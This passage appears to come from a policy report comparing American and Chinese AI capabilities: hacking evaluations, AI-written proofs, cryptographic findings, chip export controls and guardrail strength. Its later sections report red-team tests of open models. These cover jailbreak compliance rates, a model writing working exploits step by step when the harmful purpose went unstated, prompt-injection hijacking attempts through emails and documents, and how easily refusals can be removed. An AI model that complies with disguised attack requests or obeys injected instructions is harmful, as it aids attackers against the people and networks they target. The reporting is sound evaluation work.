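| Flaws exploited fully enough to run any code on the target | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do. The tests were few and preliminary, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a difference between 0 and 20 is too large to be chance.

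The older Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws described in the report that led to Fable 5's shutdown, but K3 could not fully exploit any of the harder flaws in this test. So Fable 5's guardrails on hacking could do little to prevent the easy tasks, but in July they still restricted access to abilities that the best open-weight model lacked. That protection may not last long, because K3 completed the network attack in one run, which shows that it could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself.

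### Two American labs, the same results

American labs are much closer to one another. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes both. Each proof comes with a version for Lean, a proof-checking program.

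The problem concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with $a$ and $b$ in the first row and $c$ and $d$ in the second, they are

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

In larger tables, too, the determinant and the permanent differ only in their plus and minus signs. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent quickly, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

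Less than two weeks later, on 5 December, the two companies issued a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The Record, a security news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid.

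Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs on the same day, but they may not have finished them at the same time. If OpenAI already had a proof, Anthropic's announcement gave it a strong reason to publish at once. OpenAI may have finished weeks earlier or that afternoon.

The two efforts were also probably not statistically independent. Both companies train their models on much the same published mathematics, use similar methods, hire from the same small group of researchers and pick targets from the same lists of famous problems. If one company's model can solve a problem, the other's probably can too. Comparing the two proofs would help show how much the labs have in common, since the same unusual idea in both would point to a shared source.

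Whether the labs succeeded independently or for shared reasons, one company's decision to withhold an ability doesn't keep it out of another company's model. If only Anthropic had found the cryptographic weaknesses, its silence would have protected the public only until OpenAI's models found them too, which apparently didn't take long. The two companies could coordinate because both wanted to keep the discovery quiet, but a third lab might publish or sell it.

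Other labs can also learn from the joint statement that such weaknesses exist, though not where. If Chinese models can find them about four to eight months after American models did, they would do so between April and August 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch to newer, unaffected standards in the first half of 2027, which may be barely in time. The April to August estimate is very rough, since the lag for such a specialised ability could be much longer than average.

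### What slows replication

The strongest limit on Chinese labs is their supply of advanced chips, which US policy has both loosened and tightened. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau would consider such sales case by case instead of refusing most of them. In May, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need a licence even when they are outside China.

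Chinese labs could still rent American chips in other countries. Overseas Nvidia chips were reportedly crucial to developing Kimi K3, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) describes a US rule intended to close this route. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send American chips to a foreign data centre that would offer Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Repeating GPT-4's training would take 750 of these chips more than two years, based on a common outside estimate of the computing it used, so the limit is far too low for training a frontier model.

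Early signs suggest that the restrictions are working. Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, and the chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Both accounts come from anonymous insiders quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A lab that is behind schedule has a reason to blame US restrictions, but anyone can check that Z.AI missed its target.

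A shortage of chips also encourages labs to build more efficient models. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, the chip rule will have less effect than intended.

The leading labs' unreleased models make the true gap longer than the published one. The usual estimates compare release dates, but these labs have working models for some time before they release them. If an American lab tested a model for three months before its release and a Chinese lab released an equal one as soon as it was ready, a seven-month gap between releases would be a ten-month gap in ability. Chinese labs or the Chinese military may also have unreleased models, which would shorten the gap.

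Experts disagree about when China will have hacking models as good as the best American ones. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that, according to most assessments, China either already has them or will in slightly less than a year. K3's July results are evidence against the view that China already has them, at least for models that outsiders can test.

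The lag also depends on what the leaders do. The post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a part built with China's own chips, data and talent and a part that comes from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and researchers who return home. If American labs slowed down, followers would have less to copy and might slow down as well. A seven-month lag therefore doesn't mean that China would catch up seven months after an American pause.

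### China's own export controls

China may also limit how its technology spreads. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

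The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

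These rules can't recall K3 or GLM-5.2, which people have already downloaded. The government could still use them to keep an especially capable later model from becoming open-weight. That would slow the spread of dangerous abilities to people who can't train a model themselves and depend on labs publishing weights. But the simpler licensing suggests that China doesn't intend to give up its lead in open models.

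### The same ability with weaker guardrails

A lab that matches Claude's abilities has to build its own guardrails, and the evidence suggests that Chinese labs have put less effort into theirs. In September 2025 CAISI reported that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model complied with every request in CAISI's tests of help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

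GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. It refused most of CAISI's 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It also resisted every public attack CAISI used to try to hijack it through emails, calendar entries and documents.

But GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how openly the user stated a harmful purpose. When CAISI had it develop working exploits step by step, without saying they were for an attack, it didn't refuse any of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese models. K3's guardrails didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the test network either.

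CAISI's refusal tests compared the American models and GLM-5.2 under different conditions. CAISI used the American models as customers get them, with the companies' classifiers switched on. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, where only the model's refusal training applied. Z.AI's service may have further protections. CAISI's method is still the right one for judging the danger of a downloadable model, because an attacker can run the model in the same way.

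An attacker can also remove the remaining refusals, which takes few resources for an open-weight model. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. The UK institute, quoted by The Decoder, warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".
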